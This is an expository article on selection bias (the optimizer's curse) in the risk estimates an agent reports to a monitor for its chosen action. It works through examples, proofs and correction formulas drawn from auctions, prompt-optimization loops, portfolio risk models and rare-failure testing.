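# Selection bias in the risk estimates an agent reports for the actions it chooses

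## What a reported risk is and why choosing biases it

Selection bias in reported risk is the average gap between the risk an agent reports for its chosen action and the action's actual risk, where the gap arises because the estimate influenced the choice. It is also called the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. It can occur even when the agent is careful and honest. If someone takes unbiased measurements of several options, picks the one that measured best and reports that measurement, the figure will on average make the option look better than it is.

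An agent has a task and several ways of doing it. The agent may be a person, a planning program or a language-model agent (a language model that carries out tasks by operating software). The candidate set is all the actions whose risk the agent estimates before choosing, including those it never mentions afterwards. Each action has a true risk, which is the probability of harm if the agent carries it out, or the expected size of the harm where harm comes in degrees. The agent does not know the true risk, so it works with an estimate. The estimation error is the difference between the two. An estimate is unbiased if it averages out to the true risk over many repeated measurements of the same action.

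The agent uses a selection rule to choose an action based on its estimates. The simplest rule picks the action with the lowest estimated risk; another picks the one with the highest value of benefit minus some weight times the risk. The agent then sends its risk estimate for the chosen action, called the reported risk, to a monitor, the person or system that can allow the action, block it or ask for a review. A monitor may use an approval threshold and allow the action if the reported risk is below it.

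### Ten actions with the same risk

Suppose an agent has to update a live computer service and can choose from ten actions. Each has a true risk of 2% of causing an outage, but the agent doesn't know this. It simulates each action in 100 independent runs and uses the share of runs with an outage as its risk estimate. The simulator is perfect, so every action has a 2% chance of causing an outage in each run. The agent picks the action with the fewest simulated outages, breaking ties at random, and reports that action's estimate to the monitor.

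Each of the ten estimates is unbiased, since an action produces two outages per 100 runs on average, but the counts vary by chance. An action has no outages in 100 runs about 13% of the time (0.98^100), exactly one about 27% of the time, exactly two about 27% of the time, and three or more about a third of the time.

The probability that all ten actions have at least one outage is (1 − 0.133)^10, or 24%. In the other 76% or so of cases, at least one action has no outages, and the agent chooses such an action and reports a risk of 0%. In nearly all the remaining cases, the lowest count is one, and the agent reports 1%. The average lowest count is the probability that all ten counts reach one, plus the probability that all ten reach two, and so on, which gives 0.241 + 0.006 + a negligible remainder, or about 0.25 outages per 100 runs.

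The average reported risk is therefore about 0.25%, an eighth of the true risk, and the selection bias is about 1.75 percentage points. The reported risk is 2% or more in only about one case in 175. With an approval threshold of 1%, the monitor would approve the chosen action three times in four, although none of the ten actions has a true risk below 2%. If the agent had tested a single action and reported the result regardless of what it was, the monitor would have approved that action 13% of the time.

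### Why the lowest estimate is too low

The argument also holds when the risks are unequal, though equal risks make the arithmetic easier. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved it for a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) goes through the proof line by line, and the proof is easy to adapt to an agent that picks the option with the lowest estimated risk.

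Let r(a) be the true risk of an action a, and R(a) the agent's estimate of that risk. Let c be the action the agent chooses and s the action with the lowest true risk. The reported risk is then R(c), and the true risk of the chosen action is r(c).

1. R(c) is at most R(s), because the agent chose c for having the lowest estimate of all.
2. R(s) averages out at r(s), because the estimates are unbiased and s is a fixed action: which action is safest does not depend on how the simulated runs turned out.
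3. r(s) is at most r(c), because no action is safer than s.

So the reported risk is on average no higher than the smallest true risk in the candidate set, and the chosen action's true risk is no lower than that. The second step doesn't apply to c, so R(c) need not average out at r(c) even though every estimate is unbiased. This is because c changes with the errors, and the agent tends to choose an action whose estimate happened to be too low.

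*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) reaches the same result for a minimised cost using Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a minimum cannot exceed the minimum of the averages.

The same steps give the size of the bias as well as its direction:

average of [r(c) − R(c)] = average of [r(c) − r(s)] + average of [R(s) − R(c)]

The agent's regret, r(c) − r(s), is the extra true risk it takes on by missing the safest action. The margin, R(s) − R(c), is how far the estimate for the chosen action falls below the estimate for the safest one. Neither can be negative. In the ten-action example, all the actions are equally safe, so the regret is zero and the whole 1.75 points come from the margin. The agent could not have chosen better, yet it reports an eighth of the true risk. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) makes this point about decision trees, where the naive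 estimate of what the decisions are worth is the problem and the decisions themselves may be fine. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, also distinguishes regret from what it calls the selected winner's curse, and finds that the best correction depends on which of its targets the decision-maker cares about. For a monitor deciding whether an action should go ahead at all, the relevant error is the error in the estimate for the selected action.

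When the agent weighs benefit against risk, the proof applies to the net score, which comes out too high for the chosen action. If the agent knows the benefits exactly, the excess can only come from an understated risk. If it has to estimate the benefits too, some of the excess may come from overstated benefits, and the reported risk may be closer to the truth. The reported risk could even be too high, if one mistake inflates both estimates and adds more to the score through the benefit than it subtracts through the risk. Overestimating how many users the action will reach could have this effect.

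### When the bias vanishes

For an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, the bias is zero only if the truly safest action always has the lowest estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* states this condition as picking the best option with probability one; if there is any chance of a wrong pick, the chosen action's true risk is higher than its estimate on average. When several actions are equally safe, none of them is a wrong pick, and the condition is instead that their estimates always tie.

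There is also no selection bias if the estimates did not affect the choice. The simplest case is a single candidate action. An agent that picks randomly among its ten actions, or settles on one before running any simulation, will report a risk of 2% on average. The same holds if the agent chooses however it likes and then reports a new estimate from data it didn't use to choose.

Smith and Winkler began with three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates are independent and unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who takes it at face value should expect the result to fall short by 0.85 standard deviations. With ten options, the expected shortfall is 1.54. The bias shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than one might hope. By symmetry, the lowest of several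 risk estimates is too low by the same amount, as long as the errors are normal. The errors in the running example's outage counts are not normal, because a count cannot go below zero.

They then spread the three true values out evenly and measured how much of the bias remained. The figures printed for this case in 2006 are wrong. The consultant Tim Nieman pointed out the mistake, and Smith and Winkler traced it to their simulation model and gave new values in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The separation in the table is the distance between neighbouring true values. Both the separation and the bias are in standard deviations of a single estimate.

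| Separation | Bias as printed in 2006 | Corrected bias | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the options lie two standard deviations apart, the corrected bias is about four times the 2006 figure, which was small enough to ignore. The bias persists at that separation even though the decision-maker finds the best option 92% of the time. An estimate from 100 runs of an action with a 2% risk has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so a separation of one standard deviation means the true risks differ by roughly 1.4 points. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the original page with the wrong values.

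All of this assumes that errors are independent, but in practice estimates often share inputs. Smith and Winkler mention competing plans for an oil field that all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. Their small example of the effect also applies to risks. In the risk version, two actions have the same true risk, and each estimate is equally likely to be too low or too high by a fixed amount.

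- If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too low in 75% of cases, and the agent picks it. On average the reported risk is too low by half the fixed amount.
- If the two estimates always err together, both are too low half the time and both too high the other half. The bias is zero.
- If they always err in opposite directions, one of them is always too low, and the bias is the full amount.

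A shared error is an error that two estimates have in common. It does not change the ranking of the actions, so it adds no selection bias. But in any single case the reported risk is off by the full shared error, and comparing the candidates cannot reveal it. For example, if the agent's simulator happens to run on an unusually quiet week of traffic, all ten actions look safer than they are.

### Where the idea comes from

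Oil companies ran into the problem first. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, argued that the winner of an auction for drilling rights tends to be the company that most overestimated the oil. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains why. If a tract is worth about the same to every company and each company's experts produce an unbiased estimate, the estimates still vary widely because oil is hard to measure. High estimates lead to high bids, so the winner is likely to be a company whose experts guessed too high. The engineers wrote that a bidder who has beaten two or three others may feel fine, but one who has beaten 50 should feel ill. The number of rivals matters for the same reason that the size of the candidate set does.

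Thaler distinguishes two ways a winning bidder can be cursed. The company can lose money because it bid more than the tract is worth, or it can merely be disappointed because the tract is worth less than its experts estimated. Selection bias in reported risk corresponds to the disappointment, which can occur even when the deal is profitable. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found an average loss on 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, while Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, using different assumptions about prices and discounting, found that the companies made money on the same sales. But Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau also calculated that 12 of 18 bidders would have done better with lower bids, which suggests that many had expected too much of the tracts even if they did not lose money on them.

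Auctions won by the lowest bid are the closest match to an agent choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk. A builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost. Dyer, Kagel and Levin ran such auctions as experiments and found that the winners lost money and that managers from construction firms did no better than students.

A version of this bias arises in capital budgeting, without any rival bidders. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, recounts Brown's 1974 point that the forecasts for projects a firm adopts will look too optimistic because the firm drops the projects with low forecasts. The firm compares its own estimates and acts on the attractive ones, as an agent does with its candidate set.

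Harrison and March (1984) called the difference between the realised value and the estimate "postdecision surprise", a term Smith and Winkler later adopted. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, applied the argument to beliefs about success. His agents are rational but start from different prior beliefs. An agent that tries to pick the action most likely to succeed is then more likely to pick one whose chances it has overestimated than underestimated. The same mechanism leads such agents to overestimate how precise their estimates are, so a stated margin of error may not reveal the bias either.

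### An honest agent shows it too

Some overstatement among adopted projects would appear even with honest, experienced forecasters, but people who notice the gap tend to blame the forecaster. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey by Pruitt and Gitman in which 80% of financial officers at large American firms thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were overstated. Of the respondents, 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience, and either may well have contributed.

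The agent in the running example hides nothing about the action it chose. It ran 100 simulations, saw no outage and reported that result. But it did not tell the monitor that it had tested nine other actions the same way. Asking the agent to be more truthful about the chosen action would not change the reported risk.

General optimism is a separate fault, and the estimates for the rejected actions help distinguish it from selection bias. A generally optimistic agent gives estimates that are too low across the whole candidate set. Selection bias leaves the average over the set correct, but makes the estimate for the chosen action too low and those for the rejected actions too high on average. In the running example, all ten estimates average 2%, the chosen one averages 0.25%, and the nine rejected ones average about 2.2%. A monitor that sees only the chosen action cannot make this comparison.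 The two faults can also add up, for instance if a language model already underestimates the risk of its own actions before it chooses among them.

Habitual caution does not reliably cancel the bias either. In an experiment that Thaler describes, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, which is cautious for a bidder, yet the winning bid averaged $10.01. A bid is not an estimate, so the result does not measure selection bias directly, but it shows that a group that guesses too low on average can still produce winners who overpay. In the running example, an agent that raised every estimate by half as a precaution would still report only 0.37% on average, because an estimate of zero would stay at zero.

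The honest agent's numbers are miscalibrated in one sense. A forecaster is calibrated if, when it reports a risk of 1%, harm follows 1% of the time. The agent in the example fails this test badly, since outages follow 2% of the time when it reports 0%. Yet each of its estimates is unbiased, which means that for an action with a fixed true risk, the estimate is right on average over the results the simulation might have given. A monitor, however, has only one result and does not know the true risk. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes beneath *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. An estimate that is right on average given all the results would stay right on average after the selection, because the results already determine which action the agent picks. To make such an estimate, the agent needs some prior knowledge of how risky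 actions of this kind usually are, which 100 simulated runs of each candidate do not provide by themselves.

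## Estimating how large the bias is

Depending on how the agent chose its action, selection bias can be zero or large enough that the reported estimate leaves out most of the true risk. A monitor can roughly estimate the bias from the number of candidates, the noise in each estimate, the spread of the true risks, the overlap between the errors, and the selection rule.

### Finding the inputs

1. Count the whole candidate set. The count, K, has to come from the agent's logs, because a report on the chosen action won't contain it.
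2. Measure the noise, meaning the standard deviation of the estimation error. For a share of n independent runs it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.4 percentage points for a 2% risk and 100 runs. If the estimate is a language model's judgement, the monitor can ask for it several times and see how much the answers vary, though this misses any error that comes back every time.
3. Work out the true spread, the standard deviation of the true risks across the candidate set. Noise makes the estimates vary more than the true risks do, so the monitor subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the estimates. In the ten-action example both are about 1.96 squared points on average, which leaves a spread of zero. With only ten candidates the answer is rough, and if it comes out negative the monitor should use zero.
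4. Remove the shared error, since it does not affect which action wins. When all the candidates faced the same test cases, the monitor can subtract one candidate's results from another's case by case, so that the shared part cancels. Half the variance of those differences, divided by the number of cases, is the noise variance that belongs to one action alone. This figure then replaces the noise in steps 2 and 3.
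5. Write down the selection rule as a score that the agent maximises, such as benefit minus risk. If the agent doesn't state its rule, a log of past choices can reveal it. An agent that nearly always takes the lowest of its estimated risks is minimising risk.

### A formula for similar candidates

The formula applies to exchangeable candidates, meaning nothing distinguishes them before the agent makes its estimates. It also assumes that the errors and scores are normally distributed, and that they are independent across actions once the shared part is removed.

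Let e be the error in an action's estimated risk (the estimate minus the true risk), and let S be the action's score. Their covariance, cov(e, S), measures how strongly the two vary together.

1. For two normal quantities that vary together, the average of one is a straight-line function of the other. An action with score S therefore has an average error of cov(e, S)/var(S) times the distance of S from the average score.
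2. The agent picks the highest of K scores. On average that score lies m standard deviations above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws.
3. Putting the second step into the first gives

bias = m × cov(e, S) / sd(S)

A negative result means that the reported risk is too low. The multiplier m is 0 for a single candidate, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. It grows so slowly that a rough count of candidates is enough. A monitor that assumes ten candidates when there were twenty underestimates the size of the bias by about a fifth. The common shortcut √(2 ln K) is much too high for small sets, giving 2.15 instead of 1.54 for ten candidates.

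The table shows the formula's results for ten actions when the noise and the true spread of the risks are both 1. In the second and third rows, the agent knows the benefits exactly, and the benefits have a standard deviation of 2 in the same units as the risks.

| Selection rule | cov(e, S) | sd(S) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimated risk | −1 | √2 | −1.09 |
| Benefit minus estimated risk | −1 | √6 | −0.63 |
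| Benefit alone | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Benefit alone, with related errors | −0.5 | √5 | −0.34 |

In the first row, the score is the estimated risk with its sign reversed. An error that raises the estimate by one unit lowers the score by one unit, so the covariance between the error and the score is −1. The variance of the score is the variance of the true risks plus the variance of the errors, 1 + 1. The second row adds the variance of the benefits, 4, to the variance of the score. Differences in benefit now decide many of the choices, so errors in the risk estimates have less influence on which action is chosen. If the agent gave risk twice as much weight, the bias would grow to −0.89.

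When the agent chooses only by benefit, its risk errors don't affect the choice, so the bias disappears as long as those errors are unrelated to its errors about benefit. In the last row, the agent also estimates the benefits, with noise of 1, and tends to underrate the risk of actions whose benefit it overrates (a correlation of −0.5). Its reported risk is then too low by 0.34, even though it never used risk to choose.

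So a monitor can't correct a reported risk without knowing the selection rule. *Second Order Risk* (Shepard, 2009) makes the same point about investors. In its example, two assets have the same true volatility of 10% (the standard deviation of the return, the usual measure of risk in finance). An active manager estimates both from ten periods of returns and buys the one that looks safer, while a passive investor always holds the first. The active manager's forecasts average 8.7%, which is 1.3 points too low, and the passive investor's have no such bias. In half of the trials the two hold the same asset and have seen the same data, but they should still forecast different risks because they chose the asset differently. The formula gives about the same bias, since a standard deviation estimated from ten returns is off by roughly 2.3 points, and 0.56 times that is 1.3.

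A large bias is no reason to prefer an agent that ignores risk. The agent in the first row picks actions whose true risk averages 1.09 below the mean of the candidate set, while the agent that considers only benefit picks actions of average risk. Putting more weight on safety makes an agent's choices safer, but it also makes its reports understate the remaining risk by more.

The formula underestimates the bias when some estimates are noisier than others. An action with only a few simulated runs is more likely to be chosen by luck, and its estimate then needs a larger correction than the formula gives.

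### A ceiling for any distribution

In the running example, the true spread is zero and the noise is 1.4 points, so the formula gives a bias of 1.54 × 1.4, or about 2.2 points. The actual bias is 1.75 points, and a bias of 2.2 would put the average reported risk below zero. The formula fails because an action that averages only two outages per 100 runs has a skewed distribution of counts, cut off at zero. A monitor can instead simulate the choice by giving all ten actions the pooled risk of 2%, drawing new counts many times, applying the selection rule each time and averaging the gap between the pooled risk and the chosen action's reported risk.

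There is also a limit that doesn't depend on the shape of the errors. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, cites a bound that Aven published in 1985. For K unbiased estimates, the highest one exceeds the best true value on average by no more than

√[ (K − 1)/K × the sum of the K noise variances ]

If all the estimates are equally noisy, this is the noise times √(K − 1), or three times the noise for ten candidates. Aven's bound concerns the best true value, while a monitor needs to assess the chosen action's own risk, but the same limit applies to how far that risk is underestimated on average. The chosen action's estimate cannot be further below its true risk than the largest underestimate in the set, and applying the bound to the errors alone limits the average size of that largest underestimate. This argument doesn't depend on the selection rule, so the limit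 applies even when the monitor has no information about the rule.

The bias can reach the bound only if the errors depend on one another, so Van Hasselt isn't quite right to describe the bound as tight for independent, identically distributed estimates. With ten candidates, the bias reaches the bound if exactly one, chosen at random, looks safer than it is by three times the noise and the other nine look slightly too risky. For independent errors of equal size, the bias can be at most (K − 1)/√(2K − 1) times the noise, or 2.06 times the noise for ten candidates.

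In the running example, Aven's bound is 4.2 percentage points, which is no help because an estimate cannot understate a 2% risk by more than 2 points. With 10,000 runs per action, the noise falls to 0.14 points and the bound to 0.42, which is small enough to be useful to the monitor.

### Language models that improve themselves

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, directly tested a close relative of the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model writes four new versions of its instruction, scores them on a small set of test questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The scores measure accuracy rather than harm, so selection bias makes the winner's score too high, whereas it would make an agent's reported risk too low.

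Hu and Tang split the winner's measured lead over the average of its round into a real part and a part due to luck. The real share is the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and one candidate's noise variance. The part due to luck is the same size as in the lowest-risk row of the table above. With ten candidates and standard deviations of 1 for both the noise and the true effects, the winner measures 2.18 above the average, and half of that is real.

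All four candidates are compared with the current version, so they share the error in its score. This error cancels when the candidates are ranked against each other. It does affect their measured gains over the current version, but it averages zero on fresh questions. In the experiments, a candidate's own noise made up about 44% to 60% of the noise variance in its measured gain, so a calculation that treated all of the noise as independent would have been substantially wrong.

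To see how much of each lead was real, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 further questions held out from the loop. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were improvements. They then repeatedly picked winners on one part of the 600 questions and checked them on the rest. When they used 16 questions to choose, the winners kept between 1% and 51% of their measured lead. The normal formula predicted this share with an average error of 0.064, and using the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034. The normal formula was too optimistic where a few rewrites were disastrous, so it may also be too optimistic for risks with the same pattern.

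Keeping a change only if it appears to help adds a second selection, which biases the result even with a single candidate. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by one unit, and the measurement noise is normal with a standard deviation of one unit. The measured effect is right on average, but the loop accepts the rewrite only if the error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. Errors above +1 average 1.53, so accepted rewrites of this kind appear to raise accuracy by about half a unit on average, while each actually lowers it by one. The more harmful a proposal is, the larger the error it needs to be accepted. An approval threshold on reported risk filters actions in the same way.

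With this filter included, the model predicted the average overstatement well but could miss badly in single settings. Hu and Tang looked at 72 changes that loops had accepted in their first round, using estimates of a rewrite's typical effect from a separate pilot. The measured gains were too high by 9.1 points with 16 questions (predicted 9.0), 3.2 with 64 (predicted 3.8), and 0.1 with 256 (predicted 1.3). On one task the overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, and on another it was 1.9 against 5.9, though each of these comparisons rests on only four to six changes.

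The formula doesn't cover later rounds, because they reuse the same questions. The current version's score is then already inflated by luck, and a new version has to beat that score. With 16 questions, a change accepted under these conditions overstated its gain by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 given by the formula. The errors still accumulated over the rounds. In a pre-registered study with four combinations of model and task, the final score on the loop's own questions exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not beat the simple rule over whole runs. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias of the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

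The same thing happened in GEPA and MIPROv2, two published tools for improving prompts. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on a banking task where the real gain was 1.2. In runs with the same budget but 256 questions, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted from the number of finished candidates, because those candidates had already survived earlier selection on the same questions. In one MIPROv2 case the formula predicted too large an overstatement, 9.0 points where Hu and Tang observed 5.5. A monitor can expect only the right order of magnitude from the formula, especially if the agent refines its candidates as it goes.

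### Forecasts for portfolios built to minimise risk

Finance has the longest record of this bias, because investors can compare a portfolio's forecast volatility with how much its value later varied. Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that investors choose the mix of assets with the least volatility for a given expected return. This requires a covariance matrix, a table of how much each asset varies and how each pair moves together, which investors have to estimate from past returns. Minimising volatility then favours assets whose risk the table understates and pairs that seem to offset each other better than they do. According to *The Barra US Equity Model (USE4)* (Menchero, Orr and Wang, 2011), more than 40 years passed before anyone demonstrated with data that volatility forecasts for these portfolios are systematically too low.

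The candidate set here is every possible mix of assets, so K is infinite and the earlier formula doesn't apply. The number of assets replaces K, since each extra asset gives the optimiser another way to exploit the noise. For N assets and T past observations, Shepard shows that the forecast volatility is about (1 − N/T) times the true volatility. With 500 stocks and four years of daily returns, the forecast is about half the true volatility. The correction needs only N and T, which the investor knows.

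Pafka and Kondor (2002), in *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II*, had found the same ratio with simulated returns, where the true risk is known. For 100 stocks and 600 days the forecast was 84% of the volatility that followed, and for 500 stocks and 750 days it was 33%. The second case also shows both parts of the bias from the earlier proof. The forecast was 0.57 times the lowest achievable volatility, and the chosen portfolio's true volatility was 1.73 times the lowest achievable. This agent therefore takes more risk than necessary as well as underreporting it, whereas with the ten equally risky actions only the report was wrong.

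On real returns of US stocks from 1991 to 1996, again with 100 stocks and 600 days, the forecast was about 74% of the realised volatility. A simple rise in market volatility after the forecast cannot explain this gap, because the figure was 69% when Pafka and Kondor swapped the two periods. When they put alternate days into the two samples, which evens out changes over time, they got 82%, close to the simulation. Changing markets therefore add to the understatement, but selection accounts for most of it. For portfolios with fixed weights, which serve as the control, the measured risk was right on average, even with as many stocks as days. Shepard ran a similar check on large US stocks over the ten years to April 2009. Forecasts for optimised portfolios were too low in every setting, while those for random portfolios of the same stocks showed no such bias. The corrected forecasts were nearly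 as accurate as those for the random portfolios.

Commercial risk models reduce the problem by describing thousands of stocks through a few dozen common factors, such as industry or company size. Menchero and colleagues at MSCI, an index and risk-model company, tested one over 191 months from 1995 to 2011. They rearranged its factors into uncorrelated combinations and ranked these by forecast volatility. The combinations that looked safest were about 40% more volatile than forecast, while forecasts for the riskiest were mostly accurate. They also built 100 portfolios to minimise forecast risk, each with a different random set of expected returns. The model understated the risk of all 100 by more than chance could explain.

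Their correction simulates the selection by treating the estimated matrix as the truth, generating artificial histories of returns from it, and estimating a new matrix from each history. Because the "true" matrix is known, they can measure how far the new estimates understate the risk of each combination. The correction then raises the original forecasts by the same proportions. These increases were too small, because real returns are not normal and their behaviour changes over time, so Menchero and colleagues enlarged the adjustments by a factor of 1.4, chosen to fit the data. The enlarged version essentially removed the bias for the 100 portfolios, but it slightly overstated the risk of some individual factors, so the released model uses the milder version. Menchero, Wang and Orr (2012) later reported in a journal article, *Improving Risk Forecasts for Optimized Portfolios*, that portfolios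 built with the adjusted matrices were also less volatile in practice.

The bias can become extreme when the number of stocks far exceeds the number of observations. Goldberg, Papanicolaou and Shkolnik (2017), in *The Dispersion Bias*, traced it to errors in estimating how strongly each stock follows the market. Noise makes these sensitivities look more varied than they are, and the optimiser builds a portfolio in which the estimated sensitivities cancel out but the true ones don't. The portfolio therefore keeps market risk that the forecast omits. They proved that, for a fixed length of history, the ratio of forecast variance to true variance falls to zero as stocks are added. They correct the bias by moving the estimated sensitivities toward a common value.

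In *Portfolio selection revisited* (2024), Shkolnik, Kercheval and colleagues extended the remedy to several factors and to portfolios with a target return. They tested it on 400 simulated markets with 125 days of returns each. The table gives the forecast volatility as a share of the true volatility.

| Stocks to choose from | Standard estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.77 | 1.26 |
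| 1,000 | 0.61 | 1.17 |
| 2,000 | 0.48 | 1.12 |
| 3,000 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 1.02 |

With 3,000 stocks, the standard method forecast a volatility of 2.7% for portfolios whose true volatility was 6.7%. The corrected method slightly overestimated volatility, but the portfolios it chose had a true volatility of only 3.8%. With 500 stocks, its error was about as large as the standard method's, but it overestimated risk rather than underestimating it.

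The best correction again depends on the selection rule. In *Portfolio optimisation via strategy-specific eigenvector shrinkage*, Goldberg, Gurdogan and Kercheval (2025) fit the correction to the investor's portfolio constraints, so two investors with the same data but different constraints would correct the covariance matrix differently.

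## Rare and severe outcomes

The portfolio studies measured volatility, which is estimated from every past return. For a monitor, the more important outcomes are often those that rarely appear in tests, or that do more harm than all others combined when they occur. Selection bias is worse for these outcomes only in some respects. For a rare failure, the bias is small in percentage points but can amount to nearly the whole risk. For an average over the worst cases, the bias is larger because few observations count toward the estimate. If some estimation errors are enormous, the bias grows much faster with the number of candidates, and choosing among them may stop helping at all.

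### Failures too rare to show up in testing

Suppose each of the ten actions has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage instead of 2%, and the agent still simulates each action 100 times. Each action then has a 90% chance (0.999^100) of causing no outages in its 100 runs. The probability that every action has at least one outage is below one in ten billion, so in practice the agent always reports a risk of 0%. The table repeats the calculation for other risks.

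| True risk of each action | Average reported risk | Bias in percentage points | Bias as a share of the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.65% | 4.35 | 43% |
| 2% | 0.25% | 1.75 | 88% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.99 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.00% | 0.10 | 100% |

As outcomes get rarer, the bias shrinks in percentage points but approaches 100% as a share of the risk. It shrinks in percentage points because an estimate cannot fall below zero, so it cannot understate a 0.1% risk by more than 0.1 points.

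Selection is only part of the problem. When the true risk is 0.1%, an agent that tested a single action 100 times would also report 0% about nine times out of ten, because 100 runs are too few to detect so small a risk reliably. In the remaining tenth of cases, it would report 1% or more, at least ten times the true risk. These high estimates balance the zeros, so a single action's estimate is unbiased. Picking the lowest of ten estimates removes the high ones. Selection therefore changes the estimate the monitor sees in only about one case in ten.

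Rare failures often do more damage. If the 0.1% outage does 20 times as much damage as the 2% outage, the two have the same expected loss, but the report omits all of that loss for the 0.1% outage and 88% of it for the 2% outage. The bias in expected loss therefore gets slightly worse as failures become rarer and more severe.

Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk can still help the agent avoid a dangerous one. Suppose one of the ten actions has a risk of 1% and the other nine have 0.1%. The dangerous action shows no outage 37% of the time and then ties with most of the others, so the agent picks it about 4% of the time, compared with 10% if it chose at random, but it reports a risk of 0% whichever action it picks.

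The relative bias depends on how many failures the agent can expect to see per action. For a small risk p and n runs, the noise in each estimate is about √(p/n). If the candidates are equally risky, the bias as a share of the risk is about m/√(np), where m is the multiplier from the earlier formula (1.54 for ten candidates) and np is the expected number of failures. This approximation requires np to be much larger than the two outages per action in the original example. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that direct sampling needs about 100/P runs, or about 100 expected failures, to estimate a single probability P to within 10%. With that much data on each of ten candidates, the agent's report would still be about 15% too low. Reducing the bias to 10% takes about 240 expected failures per action, or 240,000 runs per action for a risk of 0.1%.

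With far fewer runs, the estimates give almost no information about how small a risk is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the average of n samples is nearly always zero when the probability is well below 1/n, so it cannot distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, ran into this problem while studying how three language models respond to a failed tool call. Mao set the calls to fail at random at eight rates. At the three lowest, from 0.1% down to 0.01%, no call failed in any of the 90 sets of trials, and Mao had to build a second experiment that forced a failure. Observing no failures can still put an upper limit on the risk, but that limit will be far higher than a risk this small. Records from real operation may not provide the missing information either, because they cover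 only the actions a monitor approved.

### Averages over the worst cases

When harm varies in severity, a monitor may want to know how severe the worst cases are. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. At the 97.5% level, it averages the worst 2.5%. *The instability of downside risk measures* (Varga-Haszonits and Kondor, 2008) describes the usual estimate, which sorts the observed losses and averages the worst ones, counting a fraction of an observation where necessary. An agent with 100 simulated runs of an action would thus average the worst two and a half runs and use the rest only to identify which runs are the worst.

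For normally distributed losses, the standard deviation of an estimated 97.5% expected shortfall is about 3.2 times that of an ordinary average from the same runs. If an agent picks the lowest of ten such estimates and all the actions are equally risky, the selection bias is also about 3.2 times what it would be with averages.

Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (*Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, 2015) calculated how much data an investor needs to find the mix of N assets with the lowest expected shortfall, using T past observations of each asset. For large portfolios with independent, normally distributed returns, the answer depends only on N/T and the chosen confidence level. They used an averaging technique from statistical physics that has not been fully proved in this setting, and checked the results by simulation.

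Each level has a critical ratio of assets to observations at which the error becomes infinite. At the 97.5% level this ratio is close to one half, so the investor needs at least two observations per asset for the problem to have a solution. Minimising volatility requires only slightly more than one.

The breakdown can occur when one asset or combination of assets beats another, by chance, in every period of a short history. The optimiser then takes an unlimited long position in the winner and an unlimited short position in the loser, because the data contain no period in which this trade lost money. The estimated expected shortfall falls to minus infinity, which means an unlimited gain. The advantage may vanish or reverse in the next sample.

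Well before that point, the chosen portfolio is considerably riskier than it needs to be. In the table, the second column, from Caccioli and colleagues, gives the regret, which is how far the portfolio's true expected shortfall exceeds the lowest achievable. The third column gives the figure the investor would report, found by solving their equations. The last column uses Shepard's formula for an investor who minimises volatility with the same amount of data.

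| Observations per asset | Excess over the lowest achievable shortfall | Reported shortfall as a share of the true one | Reported volatility as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 5% | 91% | 99% |
| 35 | 10% | 82% | 97% |
| 12 | 25% | 60% | 92% |
| 5 | 50% | 36% | 80% |

For 100 stocks, keeping the excess to 10% takes 3,500 observations, or 14 years of daily returns. An investor minimising volatility would need about 600 observations to do the same.

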